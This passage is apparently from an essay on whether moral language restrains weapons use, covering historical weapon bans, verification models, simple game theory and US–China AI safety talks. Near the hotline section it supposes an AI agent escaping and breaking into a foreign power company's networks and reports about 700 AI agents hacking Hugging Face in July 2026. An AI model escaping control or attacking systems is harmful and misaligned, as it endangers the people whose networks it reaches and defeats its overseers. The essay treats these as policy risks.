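There are reasons not to read too much into these surveys. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery, who repeated the Iran survey, believe Americans would be concerned about large-scale harm to Iranian civilians, according to an article in Iran Daily. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, American approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85 percent just after the war to 45 percent in 2015, so opinion has moved in the direction Tannenwald would expect.

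Another reply is that leaders, not the public, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly, an American political scientist, studied the records of 26 war games that the US government held during the Cold War. He found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. Leaders may know more about the consequences than survey respondents do, or may have absorbed a norm from their profession.

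This reply works for someone like Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, who insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with his opposition to nuclear use in Vietnam. It does not work for leaders like Eisenhower, who had no objection of their own and held back because of the public's revulsion. Evidence that this revulsion is shallow also suggests that a similar leader in the future would have less to fear from the public.

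### Which came first, the words or the restraint?

Germany, France, Britain and Russia had all accepted the 1899 declaration against gas weapons before any of them had such weapons. The declaration did not prevent gas warfare in 1915. Governments repeated the prohibition in 1925, and they showed restraint in using gas in 1939–45. They had shared language early, but it did not restrain them until armies and civilians had also experienced gas.

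The nuclear case is less clear-cut. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the UN General Assembly's first resolution called for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it, but they shared only a distant goal. Through the 1940s and 1950s, the Soviet Union proposed banning the use of nuclear weapons while it built its own, and the United States opposed a ban without verified disarmament. The United States therefore refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea before the two governments had agreed on any rule about their use. Tannenwald finds that they developed shared understandings mainly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when each had good reason to fear the other's missiles.

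The Soviet campaign against nuclear weapons was at least partly insincere, yet its moral language helped restrain the United States without any agreement between the two rivals. In 1950, Moscow's allies organized a "ban the bomb" petition that some 500 million people reportedly signed. Dulles resented the Soviet success in setting nuclear weapons apart from other weapons, but he could not ignore it, because Washington needed the support of voters and allied governments who had come to agree that these weapons were different. A government that depends less on voters and allies would feel less of that pressure.

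Tannenwald also describes some rhetorical entrapment, in which a government professes a principle for convenience and then has to honor it because openly breaking it would harm the government. Both superpowers felt obliged to attend disarmament talks to look respectable, and their attendance gave critics of nuclear weapons a permanent forum.

### Restraint in use and restraint in building

While Truman was declining to use nuclear weapons in Korea, his government was building more of them. Tannenwald reports that the American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. It passed 30,000 in the 1960s, and the Soviet stockpile later grew even larger. Dulles complained in 1953 about "spending such vast sums on the production of weapons we cannot use". He concluded that the government should break down the taboo rather than stop spending.

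The taboo may even have encouraged the nuclear buildup. A nuclear threat works only if the enemy believes it, and threats became harder to believe as nuclear war became less thinkable. Tannenwald argues that the two superpowers kept looking for more and better weapons partly to make their threats believable again.

Moral objections stopped a few projects. In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation and causes less blast damage, after a public outcry. Critics feared that a smaller bomb would be easier to use, though it was hardly crueler than the warheads already in the arsenal. American officials also abandoned plans to dig harbors and canals with "peaceful" nuclear explosions, partly because they did not want people to get used to nuclear explosions of any kind.

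The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union each went on to stockpile tens of thousands of tons of them. Governments needed a separate treaty, with declarations and inspections, to ban possession, and they did not finish destroying the declared stockpiles until 2023.

A promise that a human will approve every strike is likewise a rule about use, so a government could keep it while building thousands of drones that can fire without approval. The UN expert group's September text no longer mentions design or development.

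## Why moral limits held for some weapons and failed for others

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each condemned and feared both gas attacks and the bombing of cities, yet they bombed cities and refrained from gas attacks. Moral condemnation alone cannot explain this difference, and the comparison with AI in premise 4 depends on what else explains it.

Seven other attempts to limit weapons help to identify the features that matter.

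| Rule | Main complaint | Military value | Could outsiders see a violation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Needless suffering | Low | Yes, from the wounds | Armies mostly keep to its purpose |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Danger to undefended towns | Unknown, later high | Yes | Lapsed; both world wars included city bombing |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | Civilian crews left to drown | High | Usually | Collapsed in wartime |
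| Biological weapons, 1972 | Spreading disease | Uncertain | Rarely | Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Permanent blindness | Modest | Yes, from the injuries | Has largely held |
| Antipersonnel landmines, 1997 | Civilians maimed long after wars | High for defense | Usually | Five parties have left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Unexploded bomblets | High | Usually | One party has left |

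### Bans that cost little

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, for use against ammunition stores. A version from 1867 also exploded inside people. Russia did not want to use it or let its rivals use it, and in 1868 it persuaded other European powers to ban explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The St Petersburg Declaration, which contained the ban, called weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" contrary to the laws of humanity.

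Armies now ignore the letter of the ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that they use tracer rounds and small grenades that weigh less than the 400-gram limit. But they do not commonly use bullets meant to explode inside the body. Going without these bullets is little disadvantage, because an ordinary bullet usually puts a soldier out of the fight.

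The 1995 ban on blinding lasers looks like better evidence for premise 3, because two rivals were working on such weapons at the time. The US Army was developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as enemy sensors. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was selling the ZM-87, a portable laser advertised as able to injure eyes from more than a kilometer away. The Pentagon canceled its system in October 1995, the same month the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted the ban. China accepted the ban in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

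Both governments made a real but small concession, since the ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy for a few minutes. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban has held partly because it is so narrow. They also find its logic odd, since soldiers may lawfully kill a man whom they may not blind. A moral limit can apparently hold without being logical, as long as it is clear and respecting it requires little sacrifice.

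Campaigners often cite the laser ban as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons before they spread. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof considers it a poor precedent, and the fact that states gave up little by accepting the laser ban supports her view.

### City bombing and submarine warfare

In 1899, delegates at The Hague imposed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. They were unsure what balloons could do and worried about undefended towns. They did not think a bomb from a balloon hurt more than a shell from a cannon. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign. In August 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians.

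Governments condemned city bombing much more strongly before the Second World War. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously declared the intentional bombing of civilians illegal. When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked all sides to refrain from it, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, although Poland had little ability to retaliate, and argued that the law protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defenses.

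Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could bomb Germany in return, than with countries that could not. His orders for the air war in 1940 limited raids to military targets and left any decision on "terror attacks" to him. Meanwhile, British crews were aiming at railways and factories in German cities, but their bombing was so inaccurate that they hit much else. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

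Scharre and Lamberth explain the contrast between gas and bombing with an idea from the American economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who cannot negotiate need a rule so simple that each can expect the other to settle on it. "No gas" is such a rule, but "Bomb the factory, not the houses beside it" is not, because a raid that misses looks the same as one that breaks the rule. Leaders could also keep gas locked in depots, but they had to trust bomber crews to find the right target in the dark.

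The submarine rules had a different defect, which was that submarines could not easily follow them. Under a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe. This meant surfacing, where a submarine is easy to ram or shell, and a submarine has no room for another ship's crew. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules. He relaxed the order within weeks, as Britain armed its merchant ships and had them report submarines by radio. The United States had accepted the same rule in 1930, but hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

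The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not count this toward his sentence because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way. The rules failed because they required submarines to give up the stealth that made them useful, not because people had come to think it was acceptable to let sailors drown.

### The Soviet germ weapons program

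The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention avoided both defects because it banned the weapons completely and few generals thought they needed them to win. It also drew on centuries of revulsion against poison and disease, but it did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the program's full scale only from scientists who defected, the first in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

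The secrecy suggests that Soviet leaders expected consequences if they were caught, so the shared language affected what they were willing to admit but did not stop them from building the weapons. Scharre and Lamberth still classify the convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is generous given that one of the two superpowers violated it for most of its first two decades.

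### Landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's 1980 rules on landmines allowed armies to use mines if they took steps such as marking minefields and keeping them away from towns. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. When the parties met in 1995, only 14 supported a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the CCW, where no single state could block it, and 122 states signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Many of the same campaigners pushed for the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 94 states signed in Oslo in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

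Both treaties state a total ban and put the exceptions in the definitions. The landmine treaty, for example, bans mines that a person sets off but not those designed to be set off by a vehicle. The cluster munition treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each is heavy enough, aims at a single object and can disable itself. Australia insisted on this exemption so that it could keep an artillery shell that releases two antitank munitions.

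The landmine treaty has had large effects. By 2022 states had removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals, and even the United States had promised in 2014 not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. No party to the cluster munition treaty is confirmed to have used the weapon since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). But Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many governments joined after the Cold War because they thought they no longer needed these weapons.

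After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first countries to leave the landmine treaty. Their withdrawals took effect in 2025 and 2026, with Poland's the last, on 20 February 2026. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that all five cited the growing threat from Russia, and that Poland and Finland are preparing to bring mines back into their arsenals. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, also to strengthen its defenses against Russia.

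Ukraine is still a party to the landmine treaty but says it has "suspended" it for the duration of the war. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this. Ukraine has been making new mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped by drones. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, and The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that 87 percent of them were civilians.

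These withdrawals are among the clearest evidence against premise 3, because they came when the commitment became a burden. The departing governments still used the same moral vocabulary and endorsed the principle behind the rule they were abandoning. When the Polish and Baltic defense ministers proposed leaving, they said they would keep protecting civilians under international humanitarian law (IHL).

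Some evidence points the other way. The five governments left openly, through the treaty's own procedure, instead of cheating. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. About 162 countries remain, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026 during a conflict. But Russia never accepted the ban and has used mines in Ukraine on a scale not seen for decades. The states that left felt threatened by a rival outside the treaty, which is a bad sign for any AI agreement that leaves out one of the three main powers.

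### What a review of 44 attempts found

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to the cluster munition treaty. They judge that six failed outright: the medieval popes' ban on crossbows, the 1899 ban on gas shells, the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities, two attempts to control submarines, and the CCW's original landmine rules.

The causes can be sorted into two groups. States must first want a limit, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is. The limit must also be workable, which requires a clear line, states that are able to comply, and some way to check whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few countries' cooperation is essential.

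A weapon's usefulness matters most to whether a moral limit on it holds. Crossbows let a barely trained commoner kill an armored knight, and they were in widespread use within decades of the second papal ban. The simplicity of the limit matters next, since total bans have lasted better than rules that permit a weapon for some purposes. Legal form seems to matter little. States have broken binding treaties in wartime, while the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs in large numbers, although no treaty required it. Formal inspections are not always necessary if governments can see enough for themselves to judge whether others are complying.

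Fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than disapproval does, according to the review. Of its findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with premise 3. In the First World War, German soldiers carried bayonets with a saw edge for cutting wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. The enemy's moral outrage mattered because enemy troops could act on it, and Germany withdrew the bayonets after hearing that British and French troops were torturing and killing any prisoner found with one.

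The review has weaknesses as a guide to AI. It draws its factors from the same cases they are supposed to explain and has no independent measure of horror or usefulness, so once a ban has held, it is easy to decide that the weapon was never very useful. The review also accepts that restraint can come from "internal norms of appropriateness" as well as fear, but it does not try to separate the two, which is what premise 3 requires. And it rated the landmine treaty generally successful before any country had left it.

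### Why rivals rarely agree to inspections

An arms race is expensive for both sides, so rivals should often prefer a deal that preserves the same balance at lower cost. They rarely make one, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection.

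Their model shows how much transparency is enough. Suppose Belmark, one of the two imaginary rivals, has promised Avaria not to build a weapon. Leaving out a small discount for the future, Belmark will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that Avaria detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that Belmark would lose if Avaria found out, G is Belmark's gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

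Let λ be 0.2, S be 6, G be 20 and k be 1. The expected net gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. If Avaria has only spies and satellites, which detect 10 percent of cheating, Belmark's expected loss is 0.28 × 6, or about 1.7. This is less than the expected gain, so Belmark cheats. To deter it, Avaria would need to detect at least 37.5 percent of cheating. Inspectors might achieve that, but if they would also learn too much about Belmark's defenses, no deal is possible.

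Coe and Vaynman find that inspections risked exposing a state's weaknesses to its rivals in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

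Morality is easy to add to the model. Suppose Belmark's scientists find the weapon disgusting, so some refuse to work on it and the government has to pay the rest more. If this raises k from 1 to 2.5, the expected profit from cheating falls to 1.5, and Avaria's 10 percent detection rate becomes high enough to deter it. Moral revulsion can therefore replace some inspections, but only if the people who would do the cheating feel it. In the Soviet germ program, too few people evidently felt it.

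The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later compared 24 technologies to find out which make inspection hardest. They looked at whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and at how widely armies and economies use each technology. Long-range missiles became easier to limit in the 1970s, once the superpowers had moved them into silos that looked nothing like the launch pads for space rockets. Satellites became harder to limit. Negotiators failed to ban antisatellite weapons partly because almost any maneuverable spacecraft could serve as one, and the Soviet side kept trying to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban.

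States have reached almost no agreements to limit widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong to the same group of technologies. They suggest that governments regulate behavior that others can observe rather than a system's capabilities.

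*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic about verifying limits on the development of large AI models, but these checks do not cover how armies use the models.

### Three military uses of AI

Scharre and Lamberth observe that a ban on all military AI would be about as unrealistic as a ban on military use of industry would have been in 1899. Governments can only limit particular uses. The table applies the review's factors to three such uses. The ratings are rough judgments.

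| Factor | AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons that target people | AI that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived horror | High | High, but disputed | Low |
| Military value | Low | High | Very high |
| Clarity of the line | Clear at the moment of launch | Fairly clear | Unclear |
| Can rivals see a violation? | Probably not | Rarely | Almost never |
| Countries that matter most | Nine | Dozens | Dozens |

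**Nuclear launch.** A leader who lets software launch nuclear weapons gives up his most important power. The main military argument for it is that a machine could retaliate after an enemy had killed the leadership. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but as far as outsiders know, it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. A ban would resemble the ones on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, because the rule would be simple and governments would give up little. Scharre and Lamberth warn that rivals could probably not observe AI inside a nuclear command system. That matters less here than elsewhere, because a government has so little to gain from cheating.

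**Weapons that target people.** The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people but permit some that target tanks. The closest precedent is the landmine treaty, which bans mines that people set off but allows those that vehicles set off. The distinction is fairly clear on paper, but autonomous weapons are becoming more useful because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and software can then finish the attack. A threatened country would have the same reason to leave a treaty banning them as Finland had to leave the landmine treaty. Rivals also could not see each other's software to check compliance. Scharre and Lamberth suggest avoiding this problem by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they carry, but few armies would now agree to that.

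Software that sorts through intercepted calls and satellite images to suggest targets looks more like an office program than a weapon. Nobody proposes to ban it completely, so a rule would have to specify how carefully an officer must check each suggestion. Like the failed rules on bombers and submarines, such a rule would limit how armies use a permitted tool, and the checks would take up much of the time that armies want the software to save.

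Violations would also be very hard to detect, because a bomb dropped after a careless approval looks like any other. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender marked as a target. The Israeli army replied that its analysts examine every target independently. Outsiders heard about this only because officers talked to a journalist, and still cannot check which account is right.

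Premise 4 is therefore fairly strong for nuclear launch decisions, where AI resembles the weapons states agreed to give up, but weak for target recommendation, which resembles the cases where shared moral language failed.

### Condemning what a machine does

A defender of premise 4 could reply that this comparison gives too much weight to the technology. People can condemn a use without condemning the tool. Chlorine purifies drinking water and supermarket checkouts use lasers, yet governments banned gas attacks and blinding lasers without defining chemistry or optics. A 1977 treaty bans changing the environment as a method of war, whatever the technique. Scharre and Lamberth themselves advise that early bans on new technology should focus on what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details go out of date. So people could stigmatize letting a machine choose whom to kill, even if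 the same software has civilian uses such as sorting mail.

Attaching stigma to a function rather than a technology is a good answer to the claim that AI is too general to limit. Violations would still be hard to see, because a careless approval leaves no telltale injury as a blinding laser does. Germ warfare is the more relevant precedent. Its stigma was already attached to a function, spreading disease, while the technology had many other uses. The Soviet Union hid its program behind medical research for almost twenty years.

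A stigma could still influence people on the inside. Defectors exposed the Soviet program, and officers exposed the use of Lavender. If analysts thought it shameful to approve targets without looking, some would refuse and others would talk, which would make cheating harder, as it did for Belmark. But people can refuse or talk more safely in the United States than in China or Russia, so the same stigma would restrain the United States more, and American generals would have reason to object to it.

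## What moral language adds to mutual interest

If the same stigma restrains some rivals more than others, governments might do better to leave morality out and cooperate only against dangers that both sides fear. Many people who promote American–Chinese talks on AI take this view.

### The case for leaving values out

The unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks have continued through a pandemic and two changes of US president. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, one of the American participants, attributes this to mutual interest rather than trust. Both governments worry that terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and that AI could draw them into a war neither wants.

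*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that official talks work in a similar way. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. The governments would not trade concessions, and they would not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". The proposal follows *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), which uses the term "AI safety in parallel" for an approach in which each country takes precautions for its own benefit, whatever the other does.

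Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, recalls that during the Cold War the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. A Soviet accident could have started a war, so the United States had a selfish reason to help. Similarly, if an American company found a reliable way to stop AI agents from escaping, the United States would want China to have it, because an escaped Chinese agent could attack American networks.

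MacCarthy and Schonander explain the leaders' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons in the same way. Each government already wanted people to control its own weapons, so the diplomats only negotiated when to announce the policy. If that is right, the moral wording added little.

### Hotlines and notifications

The main practical results of this approach are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement to reduce the risk of crises at sea. War on the Rocks (2026) places the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 in this tradition.

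Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's computers. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell whether it is an accident or the start of an attack. An American official calls Beijing, says it was an accident, identifies the agent and explains how to block it. He would say it was an accident even if it wasn't, so his word alone is weak evidence. But the engineers can check whether his instructions work, and an attacker would be unlikely to provide working instructions.

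The example is realistic. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xiao Qian notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the incident. Xiao, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the talks, suggests that each government start by designating emergency contacts.

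A communication channel between rival states is only useful if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments can also easily abandon agreements to communicate or share information. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

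Rival governments don't need a shared moral vocabulary to set up a hotline, but they can use a hotline only to deal with events that neither of them intended, not with a weapon that one of them builds on purpose.

### What *anquan* means

Even to discuss shared dangers, rival states have to agree on what those dangers are. In September 2026 Bessent said he wanted the US and China to agree on which dangers should take priority, and mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who don't work for any government (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

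Translation makes this harder. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". An American who hears that China takes AI *anquan* seriously may think of runaway systems, when the speaker means protecting networks from hackers or keeping a chatbot from criticizing the Communist Party. Sheehan's 2024 article describes how Chinese leaders for years called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", apparently with national security and state control in mind.

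"Safety" can include political censorship, as Chinese rules issued in March 2025 show. The rules require developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). One set of sample questions checks whether a model recognizes that advocating human rights can threaten state power. If American officials offered to exchange safety tests without specifying which ones, they could receive tests of whether a model censors political content.

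Chinese officials have other fears. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a government-backed framework that warns about terrorists getting weapons knowledge from AI and about people losing control of advanced systems. The framework recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the priority.

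Diplomats can avoid much of the confusion over the word "safety" by naming a specific harm, such as a model that helps to make a virus more infectious. But choosing which harms to name is partly a moral decision. Beijing counts free discussion of Taiwan's democracy as a danger, while Washington would regard suppressing it as an abuse. An approach based only on mutual interest works by leaving such cases out, without finding a neutral meaning for "safety".

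### When interest is enough

A simple game shows the limits of mutual interest. Avaria and Belmark, the two imaginary rivals, each decide whether to build drones that choose human targets, without knowing the other's decision in advance. In each cell of the table, Avaria's payoff comes first, and *b* is what a country gets if it builds alone.

| | Belmark restrains | Belmark builds |
|---|---|---|
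| **Avaria restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, *b* |
| **Avaria builds** | *b*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. What Avaria should do depends on *b* and on *p*, the probability that Belmark restrains.

**If building alone yields 3,** restraint gives Avaria an average of 4*p* and building gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is at least as good when *p* is 2/3 or more. Neither country wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will keep its word.

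**If building alone yields 5,** building gives Avaria 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint would do as well only if *p* were at least 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Avaria therefore builds even if it is certain that Belmark will not, and Belmark reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, although mutual restraint would have given each 4.

Now suppose the two countries promise to restrain, and breaking the promise costs the government *c*, perhaps in lost votes or allies. In the second game, restraint pays when

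4*p* ≥ 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *c*, or *p* ≥ 2 − *c*.

A payoff loss between 1 and 2 makes the second game like the first, in which each country restrains if it is confident enough that the other will. A loss of 1.5, for example, lowers the confidence required to 1/2. A loss below 1 does not change either country's choice, because even certainty that the other will restrain is not enough.

It is often hard to tell which game a government is playing. In September 2026 Bessent said that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He seems to describe the first game with a low *p*, in which a credible Chinese offer could change his mind. Trump's remark that a country in the lead does not "open it up" fits the second game better, since no offer would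 change his mind in that game.

The danger of losing control of AI is probably closer to the first game, since an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. Autonomous weapons seem closer to the second, because an army gains most from them when its enemy has none. Moral language could help by raising *p*, by marking an obvious line between restraining and building, or by raising *c*.

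### Can moral words create trust?

Suppose Avaria declares that no machine should decide to kill. Belmark can't treat this as evidence that Avaria will restrain itself. In both games, even a country that plans to build gets 3 or 5 instead of 2 if the other restrains itself, so a dishonest Avaria would make the same speech as an honest one. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games like the first, in which both players would gain from being believed.

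Moral language is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker did not choose it for a rival's benefit. The phrase "always under human control", which Xi now uses with American presidents, appeared in a Chinese expert committee's ethical norms for AI in September 2021, two years before Xi put it into an international initiative. Sheehan and Singer think the framework recommending circuit breakers was also written mainly for Chinese readers, since its sponsors released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the UN meetings that followed. Both documents suggest that the Chinese concern about control is partly sincere, though neither mentions giving up a useful weapon.

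People who argue from interest sometimes use moral arguments too. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe an unofficial American trip to China to discuss loss of control over AI. They called common cause with China "a strategic choice", yet one of them drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. They came home convinced that there was a basis for dialogue. They had also presented technical methods and an early-warning system, so there is no way to tell how much the philosophy contributed.

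Moral language can also reduce trust. A column in Jewish World Review argues that China already takes AI risks seriously, and that the hard part is persuading its officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. An American speech about responsible AI, given the same week as new limits on chip exports, could make that harder. The column concludes that trust is unrealistic, but that each side could let the other see more of what it is doing. That would probably raise *p* more than any declaration.

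### Marking an obvious line

Thomas Schelling, whose idea about simple rules Scharre and Lamberth applied to poison gas, once asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Both choices stood out, and each person expected the other to notice them, though neither was especially convenient. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

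Avaria and Belmark have a similar problem, because "restraint" could mean many things. They could limit themselves to 5,000 drones, or allow drones to hunt people only within 20 kilometers of the front. With any such limit, either state could ask why the number should not be slightly higher. The rule "no machine chooses a person to kill" stands out from these possibilities, as "no gas" did in the Second World War. Soldiers and voters can understand it without reading a treaty.

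Mutual interest alone does not give rival states as clear a line as moral language can. Before the September talks, Chinese state television said that the two governments should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress thinks any serious discussion would have to start with that distinction. But a model that finds flaws in software is both a threat and a product, so two reasonable people could classify it differently.

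The moral line is less clear when applied to specific weapons. The American and Chinese glossaries disagree about whether a person who launches radar-hunting munitions has chosen their targets. Two governments can use a slogan to agree roughly where a line should be, but they still have to specify which weapons fall on each side. The line also helps only if both countries want to stay behind it. In the second game, where there is no penalty for breaking a promise, both would cross the line even though they recognized it.

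### Making a broken promise costly

Moral language matters most to the second game if it can raise *c*. In a 2001 study of the European Union, the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how this might happen. In the 1990s several members had reasons to keep out the poor countries of Eastern Europe, which would compete with them for subsidies. But these members had said throughout the Cold War that their community was open to all European democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted these promises back to them, and the reluctant governments could not object openly without looking like hypocrites. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

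This is rhetorical entrapment, which Tannenwald also saw in the superpowers' disarmament talks. Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, two American political scientists, argued in 2007 that a critic wins by leaving a government no reply that its audience would accept, even if nobody's mind changes. Their example was the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Israeli politicians often said that military service earned a citizen equal treatment, so they found it hard to deny it to the Druze.

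Two conditions stand out in these cases: the government needs an audience whose opinion it cares about, and its words must not leave it an easy excuse. EU members and Israeli citizens share institutions in which they have to answer each other. Rival states mostly do not, so the Helsinki Final Act is a more relevant test.

### What Moscow signed at Helsinki

The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since 1954, mainly so that other governments would accept the borders left by the Second World War. It got most of what it wanted in the Final Act of 1975, which called Europe's frontiers "inviolable" but still allowed states to change them peacefully and by agreement.

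West European governments insisted on human rights in return. The 35 signatories of the Helsinki Final Act promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and to make it easier for divided families to reunite. These promises worried some Soviet leaders, according to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko assured them that they would remain masters in their own house. The Act was not legally binding, and it also promised non-intervention in other states' internal affairs. Soviet newspapers printed the whole text.

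In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence about political prisoners, persecuted believers and people the Soviet government would not allow to emigrate, and sent reports to the governments that had signed the Helsinki Final Act. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and Czech dissidents cited the Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. The US Congress created a commission to monitor compliance. At review meetings in Belgrade and Madrid, Western diplomats read out the names of prisoners in front of Soviet diplomats.

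The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these promises helped bring down communist rule. They gave scattered dissidents a common cause, made it harder for Western governments to ignore them, and influenced the reformers around Mikhail Gorbachev.

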